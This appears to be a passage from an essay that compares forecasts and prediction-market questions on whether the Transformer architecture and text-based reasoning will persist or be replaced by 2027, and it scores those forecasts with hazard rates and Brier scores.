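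*My AI Predictions for 2027* contradicts *AI 2027* by forecasting that language models will still reason in text in 2027. Both forecasts would be wrong if leading companies switched to neuralese in September 2027, five months later than *AI 2027* predicted.

Other forecasts of new methods are less specific. In about September 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 65% chance that "high-impact" research on reducing the data language models need for pretraining would appear before 2026. So many papers claim to do this that the answer depends mostly on what counts as high-impact.

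Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* sets stricter conditions. The architecture must differ meaningfully from a Transformer or combine one with substantial other components, and the model must be much better than earlier ones in some important way. Mixture of experts doesn't qualify, but a diffusion-based language model could. The market stood at 46%, which reflects the opinions of only three traders.

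A prediction that something will happen can't be proven wrong unless it has a deadline. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* discusses a bet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a new architecture will come after the Transformer. Altman gave no deadline, so if nothing has replaced the Transformer by 2040, he could still say that a replacement will come later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's report had a similar weakness. He expected a new approach to AI to make her calculations irrelevant, much as new knowledge made aeroplanes possible between 1900 and 1920, but he didn't say what it would be. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and the reasoning models of 2024 were a smaller change in the trend. Someone who considers those models a new approach could reasonably give Yudkowsky more credit.

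### Persistence and novelty

The table compares forecasts that the current method will still lead on some date (persistence), forecasts that a new one will have arrived (novelty), and Cotra's rate. The probabilities are the latest given above, unless the wording differs.

| Forecast | Kind | Probability | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves about 30% a year | Rate | None | Every year | Much too low |
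| Transformer-derived models lead language modelling | Persistence | 85% in September 2024 | December 2025 | Probably correct |
| High-impact research on using less pretraining data | Novelty | 65% | End of 2025 | Depends on "high-impact" |
| A Transformer-like model leads most language benchmarks | Persistence | 98% on Metaculus, 64% on Manifold | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| A significant advance in architecture | Novelty | 46% | End of 2026 | Open |
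| Neuralese becomes worth using | Novelty | None | April 2027 | Open |
| Models still reason in text | Persistence | None | 2027 | Open |
| The most capable public multimodal model is Transformer-like | Persistence | 63% | End of 2027 | Open |
| A new architecture follows the Transformer | Novelty | None | Never | Cannot be scored |

The 85% forecast comes from another Metaculus question, and the 63% from Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which covers models that handle images or sound as well as text. The market's creator alone will decide which model is the most capable, but the market defines a Transformer more clearly than the wager does because it includes a detailed list of permitted changes.

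Forecasts of persistence have done better so far, but they are also easier. Someone who knew nothing about current research could have used a 5% annual hazard rate to give the Transformer a 94% chance of lasting from September 2024 to December 2025. The 85% forecast was less confident. If the Transformer did last, that forecast has a worse Brier score (0.02) than the base rate (0.004).

New methods are harder to forecast because several things have to happen by the deadline. Suppose a new method has a 60% chance of working at large scale. If it works, there is a 50% chance that a leading company adopts it in time, and if one does, a 70% chance that the company discloses it. The chance of a publicly confirmed success is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that the method will work can still lose a bet on it.

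A forecast that the Transformer will persist can be correct even if a major new algorithm arrives. If a much better hybrid appeared before the end of 2026, it could count as a significant advance on one Manifold market and as a Transformer-like model on another. Reasoning models were one of the largest advances in AI while the wager was running, but they had no bearing on it because their developers changed how they trained Transformers, not the architecture. Someone could have bet correctly on the Transformer in 2022 without foreseeing reasoning models.

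Traders have also disagreed about which designs count as new. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, they asked whether Mamba (a later state space model) and several other designs were Transformers. One trader bet on the Transformer because they doubted that laboratories would risk a very large training run on a new architecture, which was also why Rush expected to lose.

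Of the nine forecasts in the table, only the one for December 2025 has a stated probability, a deadline that has passed and a fairly clear result. That isn't enough to judge whether anyone can forecast new algorithms. The results due in early 2027 will add less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because many of the forecasts are about the same thing. If the Transformer keeps its lead, nearly all the forecasts that it would last will come true together, and a forecaster who answered ten such questions will have shown hardly more skill than someone who answered one.
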